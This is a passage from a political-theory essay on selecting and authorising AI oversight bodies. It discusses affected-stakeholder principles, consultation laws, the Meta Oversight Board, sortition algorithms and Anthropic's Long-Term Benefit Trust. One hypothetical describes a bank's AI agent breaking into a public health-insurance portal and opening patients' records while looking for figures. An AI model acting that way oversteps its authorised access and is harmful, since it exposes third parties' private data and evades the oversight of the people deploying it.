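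The scheme's weakness is that somebody has to measure the stakes. If the chain persuades the board that it would lose 45 units rather than 30, the penalty survives by 83 to 80. Whoever measures the stakes determines how much power each party has, so the problem of who chooses the decision-makers returns as a problem of measurement.

Even people who accept proportional votes disagree about how to weight them. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, would weight each vote only by how much the decision affects the voter, with no adjustment for social justice. They argue that the rich would not necessarily gain power by owning more, because a large sum of money is not necessarily a large interest. A billionaire may have less at stake in an investment than a poor community has in a site its way of life depends on. They also reject a proposal by Goodin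 and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. Under that proposal, an unemployed woman scored by fifty hiring tools in a month would have only a small share of her power for each decision, although each rejection might hurt her as much as the last.

A real board is unlikely to hold such a vote, but it could still use stakes as a rough guide to whom it hears from and for how long. Markets tend to do the opposite. In a chapter that Fung and Gray summarise, Thomas Christiano points out that the side with more at stake in a bargain usually has less power over it, because its alternatives are worse. For example, a low-paid restaurant worker needs the job to pay her rent, while the restaurant can hire somebody else.

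Other contributors to the same book doubt that giving people a say is the right way to protect them. Anna Stilz argues that a minority can have votes and still lose, and that being affected is a weak basis for protecting interests that justice requires everyone to respect. A law against penalising career gaps might well help a carer more than a seat on the board would. But someone has to notice the problem before a law can be passed. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a tripwire for noticing such problems. If a decision harms someone's important interests and she has no way to influence it, that is a reason to investigate, whatever the remedy turns out to be.

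### People who do not know

People can't take part in a decision if they don't know that it concerns them. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes three steps towards meaningful participation, each of which depends on the one before. People need enough information to decide whether to take part, then a real chance to refuse, and then some power over what happens as a result. The study defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. They only partly overlap with third parties. A job applicant is clearly a secondary stakeholder if her CV helps to train the hiring tool, but less clearly so if the tool only rejects her.

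The researchers interviewed 12 people for about an hour each: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. Sabrina (the names are pseudonyms) moderates an online community as a volunteer. She knew that its content was training language models, but could refuse only by leaving a community that meant a lot to her. Fiona, a paid moderator, agreed to work that her employer described as slightly challenging, and then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She did not realise that her work was training an AI system. Falen had a much better experience labelling therapy sessions for a mental-health company, where she can turn down a session that is too distressing and get another.

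The researchers and developers in the study were mostly trying to do the right thing. They could explain a project to people in a workshop, but not to everyone whose writing had ended up in a dataset. One of them, Maddie, wrote online articles to inform the public about language models, but felt the effort was hollow because she did not know whether it reached the people whose data she used.

Twelve interviews can identify the obstacles people face, but not how common they are. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, and accepted only people who had worked on AI, campaigned about it or contributed data to it. Everyone they interviewed therefore knew of some connection with AI. People unaware of any connection, such as those in the recruitment agency's files, would not have known to reply.

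People can be even further from the system that affects them. In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. While looking for some figures, the agent breaks into the data portal of a public health insurance scheme. It opens a few patients' records but copies nothing. The agent's developer finds out within days but tells the government only three months later, and the patients hear nothing until then.

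The agent reached the patients' records although none of them had bought or used it. The developer's rules for its agents do not bind the patients, so the strict all-subjected principle gives them no say over those rules. Their claim is weak if only actual effects count, because the agent did little harm, but much stronger if possible effects count, because an agent that can break into a health portal could have done far worse. For those three months the patients could not demand an explanation, because neither they nor their government knew the agent had reached the records.

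### How the law names the affected

Some laws now require organisations to identify the people their systems affect, and a few require them to ask those people for their views. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) surveys these duties, most of which are weak, as they stood in the European Union and the United States in early 2025.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has some of the firmest wording. An organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data must assess the impact and, where appropriate, "seek the views of data subjects or their representatives" as part of the assessment. Data subjects are the people the data describe, so in the hiring case they include the people in the agency's files as well as the applicants. But official guidelines suggest that a simple survey could be enough, and regulators don't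 review every assessment.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, and its preamble gives online recruiting with no human involved as an example. Where the law allows such a decision, the applicant can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. These rights are worth more to her than a survey, but she can use them only if she knows that a machine rejected her.

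The EU's 2024 AI Act requires certain organisations to set out which groups a high-risk system is likely to affect, and how it might harm them, before they start using it. The preamble adds only that they could involve representatives of those groups. An employer under this duty might have to record that its hiring tool puts carers at risk without ever speaking to one. The Act also sets up an advisory forum that includes civil society, but the European Commission picks members for their recognised expertise in AI. Kaminski and Malgieri worry that this puts policy expertise above experience of living with the systems.

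The American duties are mostly weaker. Colorado's privacy rules require companies to involve outside parties in their assessments "where appropriate" and to list contributors, which at least leaves a record. In California, a December 2023 draft would have required companies that consulted no outsiders to explain why. By November 2024, the proposed text said only that an assessment "may involve" outsiders, including consumers. The federal standards agency, NIST, recommends that companies let affected communities report problems and appeal results, but its framework is voluntary. President Biden's 2023 executive order told federal agencies to consider engaging with community and civil-rights groups about AI in public benefits, but it is no longer in force.

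Seattle's surveillance ordinance goes further than any of these in naming the people affected. City departments need the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology, and a working group of seven assesses the effect on civil liberties but can only advise. At least five of the seven must represent organisations that serve communities with a history of disproportionate surveillance, such as immigrants and religious minorities.

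Kaminski and Malgieri attribute the general weakness of stakeholder clauses to an odd alliance. Campaigners wanted communities to have power over the technology, including the power to refuse it. Regulators who preferred light regulation wanted companies to manage their own risks, and found consultation useful for that. Both groups could support a clause about stakeholders as long as it stayed vague. Kaminski and Malgieri propose treating affected people as rights-holders who could challenge a system as a group, even after it is in use. This would help the rejected carers, because each complaint would look like bad luck on its own.

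### Hard cases

The carers would first have to find one another. Each sees at most her own rejection, and only the agency or the software firm has the records that would show a pattern. A board that wants to represent people like them must get those records. It can then publish what it finds, so they have a chance to organise, or speak for them while they still don't know they are part of a group.

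Children live under the law without a vote, as Gillerke notes, and their parents usually speak for them. This works badly when the parents are the customers. If an app reads a teenager's messages and alerts her mother, a board that hears only from parents doesn't hear from the teenagers being monitored.

People in countries where a company has no office may have nobody nearby to complain to, and their own government may have little power over the company. Terry Macdonald, another contributor to the book Fung and Gray introduce, argues that communities should help regulate multinational companies directly when their governments serve the companies better than they serve their citizens. Stilz replies, in effect, that people included in a global decision may lack the information and media they need to make use of their say.

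A distant oversight body can also easily consult the wrong people. The Gates Foundation spent about $100 million on AIDS treatment and care in Botswana, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly. But infant and maternal deaths rose over the same period, and some critics argue that higher pay for AIDS work drew doctors and other health workers away from primary care. A panel of the programme's patients might have sincerely praised it without mentioning the rise in infant and maternal deaths.

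## How members are selected

Even when a body knows whose interests are at stake, someone still has to choose its members. The software firm in the hiring case could appoint a professor of employment law, ask a carers' charity to nominate someone, hold a vote among applicants or draw names at random from the agency's files. These methods would probably produce quite different boards, and perhaps different rulings on career gaps.

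### Appointment by the company

Most AI ethics boards start with appointments, because a new board has no members to choose the others. A company's directors can pick the first members themselves, as Axon's did, or give the job to a special committee. Schuett and colleagues lean towards a committee, because choosing members takes time and expertise. They suggest companies weigh candidates' expertise, diversity, seniority and public image.

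Appointment is the surest way to get expertise. A random sample of the public will rarely include anyone who can read a technical safety report, and a board without such a person depends on the company to explain it. Senior people also help on a board that can only advise, because executives are more likely to listen to them. However, appointment lets the company choose its own critics. Even in good faith it can choose badly, because people listing candidates tend to think of those they have already met, and few will think of someone the product has harmed.

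In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders who would advise it on AI. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, mainly because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google shut the council down about a week after announcing it. Schuett and colleagues think the choice of initial members contributed to the failure.

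One argument for including James was that many Americans share her views, and a council without conservatives would have left them out. But Google had picked her, so its employees could treat the appointment as an endorsement. If conservative organisations had had the right to nominate a member, they would have had to defend the choice. If she had been chosen by lottery, it would have been hard to accuse Google of endorsing her.

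### From appointment to co-option at the Oversight Board

Facebook put more effort into selecting its Oversight Board. *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (Harris, 2019) describes the plan. Search firms and participants in the company's global consultation suggested candidates. A law firm screened out people with conflicts of interest, such as current or former employees, serving government officials and large shareholders. Interviews followed, then a review of the candidates' diversity in geography, gender, politics, religion and other respects. Facebook offered seats to a few people as co-chairs, who then worked with Facebook to choose the rest. The trustees who formally appointed all the members were themselves appointed by Facebook.

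*Welcoming the Oversight Board* (Clegg, 2020) announced the first members and repeated Mark Zuckerberg's view that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety alone. Facebook had nevertheless kept a large role in choosing the board's members.

Co-option, in which sitting members choose new ones, has since replaced this joint process. In April 2023 the Oversight Board announced that Meta was withdrawing from selection and that the Board alone would choose future members once two ongoing searches had finished. It also cut its planned size from 40 to 26, which it thought better for timely deliberation. Anyone can now nominate themselves or someone else through the Board's website.

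So far the change has made little difference to who sits on the Board. All 20 people on its 2026 list joined before Meta withdrew. Carozza and San Martín, both Board members, announced in *Oversight Board Leadership Update* that Khaled Mansour's fellow members had selected him as co-chair. All three joined in May 2022, in a round that Harris (2022), in *Introducing New Members of the Oversight Board*, described as a joint choice by Meta and the Board. Evidently, members a company helped to choose can remain after it gives up its part in selection.

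Critics of the Board's composition have complained mainly about geography. The lawyer Jenny Domino pointed out in 2020 that only one of the 20 members came from Southeast Asia, where Facebook has some of its largest national audiences. Two of the four original co-chairs were American, and none came from Africa or Asia. Other critics noted the absence of anyone from an indigenous community. Where members come from affects what they take for granted. Rebecca Hamilton, a legal scholar, argued that people usually think about content moderation from the standpoint of mainstream Western communities, and so picture a state that regulates social media rather than one that abuses it.

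The 2026 list still has one member from Southeast Asia, the Indonesian journalist Endy Bayuni, and five from the United States. The Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* calls the membership "reflective of the diverse users" of Meta's platforms. The members speak more than 30 languages, which gives this claim some support. But 13 of the 20 trained in law or teach it, the others include a former prime minister and a Nobel laureate, and every biography lists a university degree.

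Co-option probably won't change that. It favors people the current members know and respect, and lawyers who have served on human-rights bodies tend to know others like themselves. Yoshino and Lemos want co-option for AI because it protects a board from the company. But if the first appointments left a group out, nobody outside the board can correct this.

### Nomination and election

Outside organisations can have a right to fill seats, which gives them much more power than a right to suggest names. The International Labour Organization has worked roughly this way for a century. Each member state sends four delegates: two for its government, one for employers and one for workers. It must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative employers' and workers' organisations. An AI company could similarly give seats to a patients' association, a trade union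 and a consumer group. Their members would already have a constituency and a staff, and would know whom they had to answer to.

This method favours people who belong to organisations. Salkin observes that gig workers and the working poor often don't realise that they share interests, and so don't think of themselves as a group. Nobody can nominate a member for them. The carers whom the hiring tool marks down are in the same position. Somebody also has to decide which organisations get seats, and a company that makes this decision may end up with much the same board that it would have appointed directly.

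An election would let users choose members themselves. In 2000 ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, let internet users around the world elect five of its directors. About 34,000 people voted, and ICANN soon gave up direct elections. Turnout was also low when Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies. In December 2012 about 670,000 of its roughly one billion users voted, and Facebook had said the result would be binding only if 30 percent did.

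With so few voters, a small organised group can win. A voting roll of account holders also leaves out third parties, and one person may hold several accounts. Elections favour people who are willing to campaign, and they work badly for groups that other voters dislike. Salkin gives the example of registered sex offenders in the United States, whom the law may bar from living near schools, parks and day-care centres. Some lawyers and scholars doubt that these rules are necessary or even legal, but few elected politicians will say so. A candidate for a seat on an AI board would have just as little reason to defend registered offenders against a faulty risk-scoring tool.

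### Selection by lot

Sortition is selection by lottery, usually with adjustments that make the group match the population on chosen traits. Organisers mostly use it for minipublics, small groups that learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Citizens' assemblies are the best-known kind. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) explains the appeal of sortition using the example of a panel on AI regulation. If organisers picked applicants who knew about technology, the panel would lean towards the young and educated, though older people and those with little access to technology also have a stake in the rules. A lottery doesn't favour applicants with the right background, and it makes packing the panel harder for organisers.

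Recruiters can still bypass random selection. Between 2017 and 2018, an employee who was supposed to recruit members for the Irish Citizens' Assembly at random found seven through personal connections. Opponents of the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether the assembly was biased.

Joining a citizens' assembly is voluntary, unlike jury service, so organisers invite thousands of people at random and select the panel from those who volunteer. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2 to 5 percent of those invited respond, and some groups respond much more often than others.

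Suppose a population is half graduates and half non-graduates. Organisers invite 5,000 people from each half to apply for a panel of 50. Eight percent of the graduates say yes, but only 2 percent of the non-graduates do.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Volunteers | 400 | 100 |
| Seats from a simple lottery, on average | 40 | 10 |
| Seats with quotas | 25 | 25 |
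| A volunteer's chance of a seat with quotas | 6.25% | 25% |
| An invited person's average chance with quotas | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A simple lottery among the volunteers would reproduce their 80 to 20 split between graduates and non-graduates. Quotas restore a 50 to 50 split by giving each non-graduate volunteer four times a graduate volunteer's chance of selection. Because invited non-graduates are a quarter as likely to volunteer, invited people in both groups have the same chance of selection on average.

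But that is only an average, because the 4,600 graduates and 4,900 non-graduates who didn't volunteer had no chance of being selected. They may have been working nights or caring for someone, or they may have thought that nobody would listen. The 100 non-graduates who did volunteer may be unusual in having the time or expecting to be heard, and a quota for education doesn't correct for that. Organisers can add a quota for any trait they think to ask about, such as trust in technology companies, but they still can't select people who would never agree to serve.

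### The algorithms behind the lottery

Real assemblies set quotas on several traits, such as age, sex, education and region, which makes the draw difficult. Older methods picked people one at a time, each time avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues found that this produced panels that met the quotas but could leave some volunteers with almost no chance of a seat. These people had many traits that were common among the volunteers, so each quota tended to reduce their chances.

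The LEXIMIN algorithm assigns a probability to each possible panel, then draws one panel at random. A volunteer's chance of a seat is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include her. LEXIMIN sets the probabilities to make the lowest such chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on.

For example, a panel of two might need one woman and one man, and one member under 40 and one over. The volunteers are two women, Ann (under 40) and Beth (over 40), and three men, Carl and Dan (both over 40) and Ed (under 40). Only three panels meet the quotas: Ann with Carl, Ann with Dan, and Beth with Ed. If organisers draw the first person at random and then pick at random from those who fit, Carl and Dan each have a 30 percent chance of selection. LEXIMIN gives each panel a one in three chance, so everyone has at least a 33 percent chance. Ann has a 67 percent chance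 because she is the only woman under 40.

When hundreds of people volunteer, there are too many valid panels to list. LEXIMIN therefore starts with a few panels and finds the fairest way to divide the probability of selection among them. It then searches for the panel that would most improve fairness, adds it and recalculates, repeating these steps until no other panel would help.

Flanigan and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4 percent. Under the older algorithm, the volunteer least likely to be selected had a chance of at most 0.03 percent, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 percent. The older algorithm left somebody with a chance close to zero in nine of the ten assemblies.

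LEXIMIN also made a public draw possible. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted the algorithm's output into 1,000 numbered panels and drew three digits from lottery machines to choose one. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that she had a 4.7 percent chance of being selected. A public draw would have made it much harder to add friends at the last stage, though it wouldn't have stopped an Irish recruiter who brought them in earlier.

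*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) later reported that people can manipulate LEXIMIN by lying about themselves, because it raises low chances without limiting high ones. In the small example, if Beth said she was under 40, her chance would rise from a third to a half, and Ed would have no chance because no woman over 40 would be left to sit with him. The opposite rule, which keeps the highest chance as low as possible, often leaves many people with no chance. In the example, it could give Dan no chance and Carl a chance of a half.

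LEXIMIN and its relatives also spread the probability over only a few panels, so some volunteers nearly always get in together or not at all. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes choosing at random among all the panels that satisfy the quotas. Organisers can easily explain this as drawing names blindly, throwing the panel back if it breaks a quota, and trying again until one fits. A faster algorithm gives the same result, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. When one set of quotas, such as age, was removed, the new method was more likely than LEXIMIN-style methods to satisfy those quotas anyway. This is useful for groups that organisers forgot to list, but the method on its own gives volunteers less equal chances than LEXIMIN does.

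Organisers therefore have to choose between kinds of fairness as well as set quotas. Quotas on single traits can still miss combinations of traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but too few young women.

### What chance does to a small board

Most AI ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members, far fewer than a national citizens' assembly. Suppose an AI company drew a board of 21 at random from the whole population, with no quotas and no refusals. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population, the chance that the board includes nobody from it is 0.95^21, or about 34 percent, and the chance that it includes exactly one is about 38 percent. The board would need 59 members to have a 95 percent chance of including anyone from the group.

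A quota can guarantee such a group a seat, but many groups are about this size. If there are ten, a randomly selected board of 21 would miss three or four of them on average. One member can fill several quotas, but 21 seats still run out quickly if the organisers also want balance in age, sex, income and region. A small board can't match the public in every respect, so its few quotas should cover the differences that matter most for its decisions. On a board that reviews a hiring tool, a quota for people with gaps in their work history might do more good than one for region.

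### Why resemblance might matter

Mansbridge's *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) defends descriptive representation in certain circumstances. One is a history of mistrust, because people with good reason to distrust outsiders may speak more openly to a member of their own group. Another is when a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that they have not yet become positions people debate in politics. A representative then has no settled view to consult and must rely partly on her own experience. Many interests affected by AI are uncrystallized in this sense. A board member who has depended on a chatbot during a bad month may notice problems that don't appear in any party's programme or advocacy group's report.

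Mansbridge also saw benefits apart from better decisions. Having members of a subordinated group in office counters the old belief that they are unfit to govern and can make an institution more legitimate to people it once excluded.

Salkin examines similar reasons for what she calls the descriptive preference principle, that a group's own members should represent it where possible. Members may understand the group better, and the group may trust them more. Letting them speak also respects the group's right to run its own affairs and keeps an outsider from taking their place.

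An outsider may still sometimes be the better choice. Audiences sometimes discount what autistic people say about autism, or what Black people say about racism, and constantly explaining oneself is tiring. Some people can't easily appear in public. Salkin mentions the documentary maker Louis Theroux, who used interviews to convey the views of sex offenders whom California was detaining indefinitely in a hospital. An outsider who represents a group in this way should presumably convey its members' own views as far as possible, and make room for them when they can speak for themselves.

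One familiar objection to descriptive representation is that it relies on essentialism, the assumption that everyone in a group shares some nature or outlook which any member can express. Salkin quotes the political theorist Iris Young, who thought it impossible to find a single common interest that overrides all the differences among constituents. Sometimes the people concerned hardly form a group at all. People who "look Muslim" to airport guards may have nothing in common except the guards' mistake. They want the guards to stop sorting them that way, and a seat for their community would not address that.

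The other objection is tokenism. A company can appoint one disabled member, put her photograph on its website and let the other 20 members outvote her. Her colleagues may also treat whatever she says as the view of disabled people in general, much as Ambor's classmates did with what Ambor said.

Mansbridge answers both objections by proposing several representatives from a group, who can disagree in front of everyone else and support one another when they agree. I find that persuasive for a parliament, but a board of 21 can't do it for every group. Three seats for a group that makes up 5 percent of the population would take up a seventh of the board. It makes sense to give several seats to a group with a great deal at stake in the board's work, and to hear from other groups in other ways.

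### A lottery for an AI ethics board

Conti and Seele propose filling AI ethics boards through "qualified informed lotteries" in *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*. Their two-step model combines random selection with stakeholder deliberation like that in citizens' assemblies. They hope it will reduce the industry's influence and make it harder for companies to use ethics boards just for appearance. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, similarly argues that ordinary people chosen by lot should shape how companies develop and deploy AI, though it has no active project on the subject.

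A lottery would usefully remove the company's control over individual appointments, though the company would still control the board's powers and budget. It would work less well for a standing board than for an assembly that meets for a few weekends. Members of Meta's board work part-time for a reported six-figure salary, and many people could not leave their jobs or families for a similar commitment, even for that pay. The people who volunteered would therefore probably be less typical than an assembly's volunteers.

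The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection to giving minipublics power over decisions, most fully in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Members start out resembling the public, but many change their minds as they hear evidence and argue about it. Deliberation is meant to have this effect, but by the end members' views may differ from those of the rest of the public. If their recommendations take effect anyway, Lafont argues, everyone else has to defer to them blindly.

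A fair lottery assures people who weren't selected that others like them had a chance to take part, but not that those others shared their values. Suppose 100 users of the companion chatbot meet for several weekends and vote 70 to 30 to let it remember intimate conversations unless a user objects. A woman who wasn't there dislikes the rule. People of her age, sex and education voted on both sides, so she can't tell how she would have voted. The evidence might have changed her mind, or she might care more about privacy than the majority did. Flanigan and colleagues recognise that members' views can move away from the public's. They think the selection process then largely determines whether people see the result as what the public would think under good conditions, whereas Lafont thinks no selection process could be enough.

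Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, defends assemblies chosen by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020). She would also let other citizens put matters on the agenda and call referendums, so they would not have to accept an assembly's decisions on trust. Alexander Guerrero argues in *Against Elections* (2014) that most voters know too little about what politicians do to hold them to account, which lets powerful interests capture the people who win office. If he is right, voters already take their elected representatives' decisions more or less on trust, and a lottery at least makes it hard to know in advance whom to bribe.

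I think Landemore's answer is stronger because it gives people outside the assembly something to do, while Guerrero's shows only that elected legislatures may have the same fault. But users of a company's chatbot normally have neither a referendum nor an election. Without an assembly, the woman who dislikes the new rule would be deferring to executives, who were never meant to resemble her. Lafont's objection is therefore a reason to deny an assembly the last word, but not a reason to do without one. Lafont herself thinks minipublics can help people contest decisions and start wider debate. The chatbot company could publish the reasons of both the 30 and the 70, and put the question to its other users before changing the rule.

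## Who authorises a body, and whether acceptance by affected people is enough

Authorizing an oversight board is separate from selecting its members. Authorization can come from the company, the law or the people the board's decisions affect. For example, a company could fill its board by a fair lottery and still be the only party that had given the board any power.

### What each source can give

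A company can promise in a charter or contract to obey a board, and users may benefit from the promise even though nobody consulted them. But the company can give the board only powers that it already has. The maker of the companion chatbot can let its board overrule the moderators or delay a new version, but it can't authorise the board to agree to anything on users' behalf, because it has no right to do so itself.

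A legislature can bind companies without their consent and give affected people rights they can enforce in court. But its power mostly stops at the border, and many of a product's users may live abroad.

For Salkin, a representative is authorised by permission, which affected people can give to an oversight body. But even permission from all 50 million users wouldn't oblige the company to listen to that body, though it might be more willing to listen if those users were ready to leave.

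| | Company charter or contract | Statute or regulator | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Deciding matters the company has handed over | Giving orders within the limits of the law | Speaking and making commitments for the people who gave permission |
| Whom it can bind | Companies that signed | Companies within the jurisdiction, willing or not | The people who gave permission |
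| Who can withdraw it | The company or its shareholders, subject to the contract | The legislature, or a court | The people who gave permission |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The AI developer Anthropic has built an elaborate form of company-made authority. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a stock-market listing, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

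It is unusual for a company's legal duties to include the people it affects, as this company's do. But under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to those people individually, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance the interests involved. A translator who lost her work to Anthropic's model Claude could not sue the directors for giving her interests too little weight.

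The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make sure Anthropic's directors balance the public's interests with the stockholders'. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are independent enough to weigh both. They have no financial interest in the company. Their Class T shares carry no right to profits but let them elect and remove four of the seven directors. They also advise the company's leaders on major decisions. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the trustees were a global-health executive, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when a trustee left to become an Anthropic executive.

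The trustees choose their own successors, and the company's founders helped to choose the first ones. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so they elect the other three directors. Frazier also said he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model. The Trust could presumably replace directors who approved such a release, but that would be a slow way to stop one.

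The Trust can choose four of the board's seven directors, but that majority is less secure than it looks. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the company's certificate at the time let the chief executive break a tie. The listing added another check on the Trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, one of the four Trust directors is a "designated" director. If the Trust names that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The Trust needs that seat for a majority. Anthropic's president, who is also a founder, sits on the committee, Reuters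 reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Critics have complained for years about what outsiders could not see of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. An early post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos repeated the point about stockholders and added that the Trust's agreement was not public and that trustees served only one-year terms.

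The complaint about secrecy is now out of date. Anthropic filed its listing documents on 26 October, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the exhibits. The complaint about shareholders holds up better. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the Trust, explains that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust, and that the required majority would rise over time. The writer known as loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that any mechanism for dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement. The October filing also provides for the possibility that the Class T shares will cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

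Some power to override the Trust is defensible, because five people who choose their own successors could become lazy or eccentric, and somebody should be able to correct them. But the people who can do so are investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also quotes the lawyers as saying that the Trust's terms can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Users and third parties have no part in this, and employees have only a small one through the vote on one director. Rijo reports that employees lose their voting shares if they join a competitor.

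In its announcement of the former Federal Reserve chair's appointment, Anthropic (2026) calls the Trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and the power to remove directors is a real check. But the trustees exercise it as guardians of a purpose, and humanity cannot complain that they have misread its wishes, much as no particular group can object when a board claims to speak for human rights. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions that the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, which is different from asking them who should pursue it on their behalf.

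### Authority from a regulator or a statute

OpenAI has a safety committee whose powers come partly from a deal with a public official. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. California's attorney general agreed not to object, on conditions that the two sides set out in a memorandum. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

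This promise is firmer than one a company makes to itself, because the person it was made to can enforce it. It also creates a weak connection to voters, since Californians elect their attorney general. But a user in Lagos has no more influence over him than over OpenAI's chief executive. The committee also has to be willing to use its power. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

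A statute can give a body authority over companies whether or not they accept it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides which medical devices may go on sale, and by early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 that use AI. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI on a four-step scale from "failing" to "strong". He rated the FDA's accountability "strong" because the agency publishes its decisions, explains itself to Congress and can recall a product. He rated its legitimacy only "adequate", partly because it is unclear whether reviewers will be able to validate generative systems. Rost stresses that these are one analyst's judgements, but he gives his reasons for each.

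Legal authority doesn't guarantee much to the people affected by a decision, however. Rost's other cases include COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing, with written warnings, although its method was a trade secret that neither the court nor defendants could inspect. Every judge who consulted the tool had proper authority to pass sentence, but Rost still rated the arrangement's legitimacy as "strained".

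### Whether elected institutions are enough

If the law can do all this, perhaps oversight bodies that represent affected people are unnecessary. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued something close to this in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). In his view, democracies already have legislatures, regulators and courts that can govern AI as they govern cars or banks, so involving the public in designing AI would largely duplicate their work.

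Participation also takes money and time, and can lead to worse decisions. Himmelreich accepts that these drawbacks are justified in some conditions: when an institution coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives, or draws them into a system of cooperation. He denies that AI meets the conditions. He argues that a sentencing tool is coercive because courts already are, and that if a hiring tool has pervasive effects, they come from a society in which people need jobs to live. He wants to achieve democratic control of AI by making existing public institutions more democratic.

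Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) answer in *Beyond Participatory AI* that AI does coerce people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it so heavily that nobody in a modern society can opt out. They also think Himmelreich is wrong to separate a system's effects from those of the society around it, because developers build values into a system when they decide, for example, what counts as a fair result.

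The argument that people can't opt out of AI may support Himmelreich's view more than it weakens it. If nobody can avoid AI, that is a good reason for a legislature to regulate it, as legislatures regulate electricity and roads, but a weaker reason for each developer to hold workshops with its users.

Maas and Moreno Inglés make a better argument, about arbitrary power. They compare a developer that consults people voluntarily to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects may live well, but only for as long as he chooses. The developer can likewise stop consulting people or ignore whatever it finds inconvenient. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore propose that the law require a trained, independent person to join the design process, suggest whom to include, and check what the developers did with the input. Developers would also have to disclose what they heard and how they used it, and participants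 could contest the result.

A legislature would have to pass such a law, so both sides want elected institutions to supply the authority. They differ over whether those institutions should oversee AI themselves or require companies to share decisions with the people affected. Even a parliament that protects carers from hiring tools is unlikely to notice that a particular model treats a thirteen-month employment gap much more harshly than an eleven-month one, but someone with a legal right to take part in the company's decisions might. Abiri also wants the important rules for AI to be made in public institutions that a political community already treats as authoritative, with a right to an impartial review.

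The argument from existing institutions fails most clearly for people whose institutions are not democratic. A Saudi dissident, for example, cannot ask an elected legislator to regulate a chatbot. An oversight body has already considered this kind of problem.

### The Oversight Board goes beyond Meta

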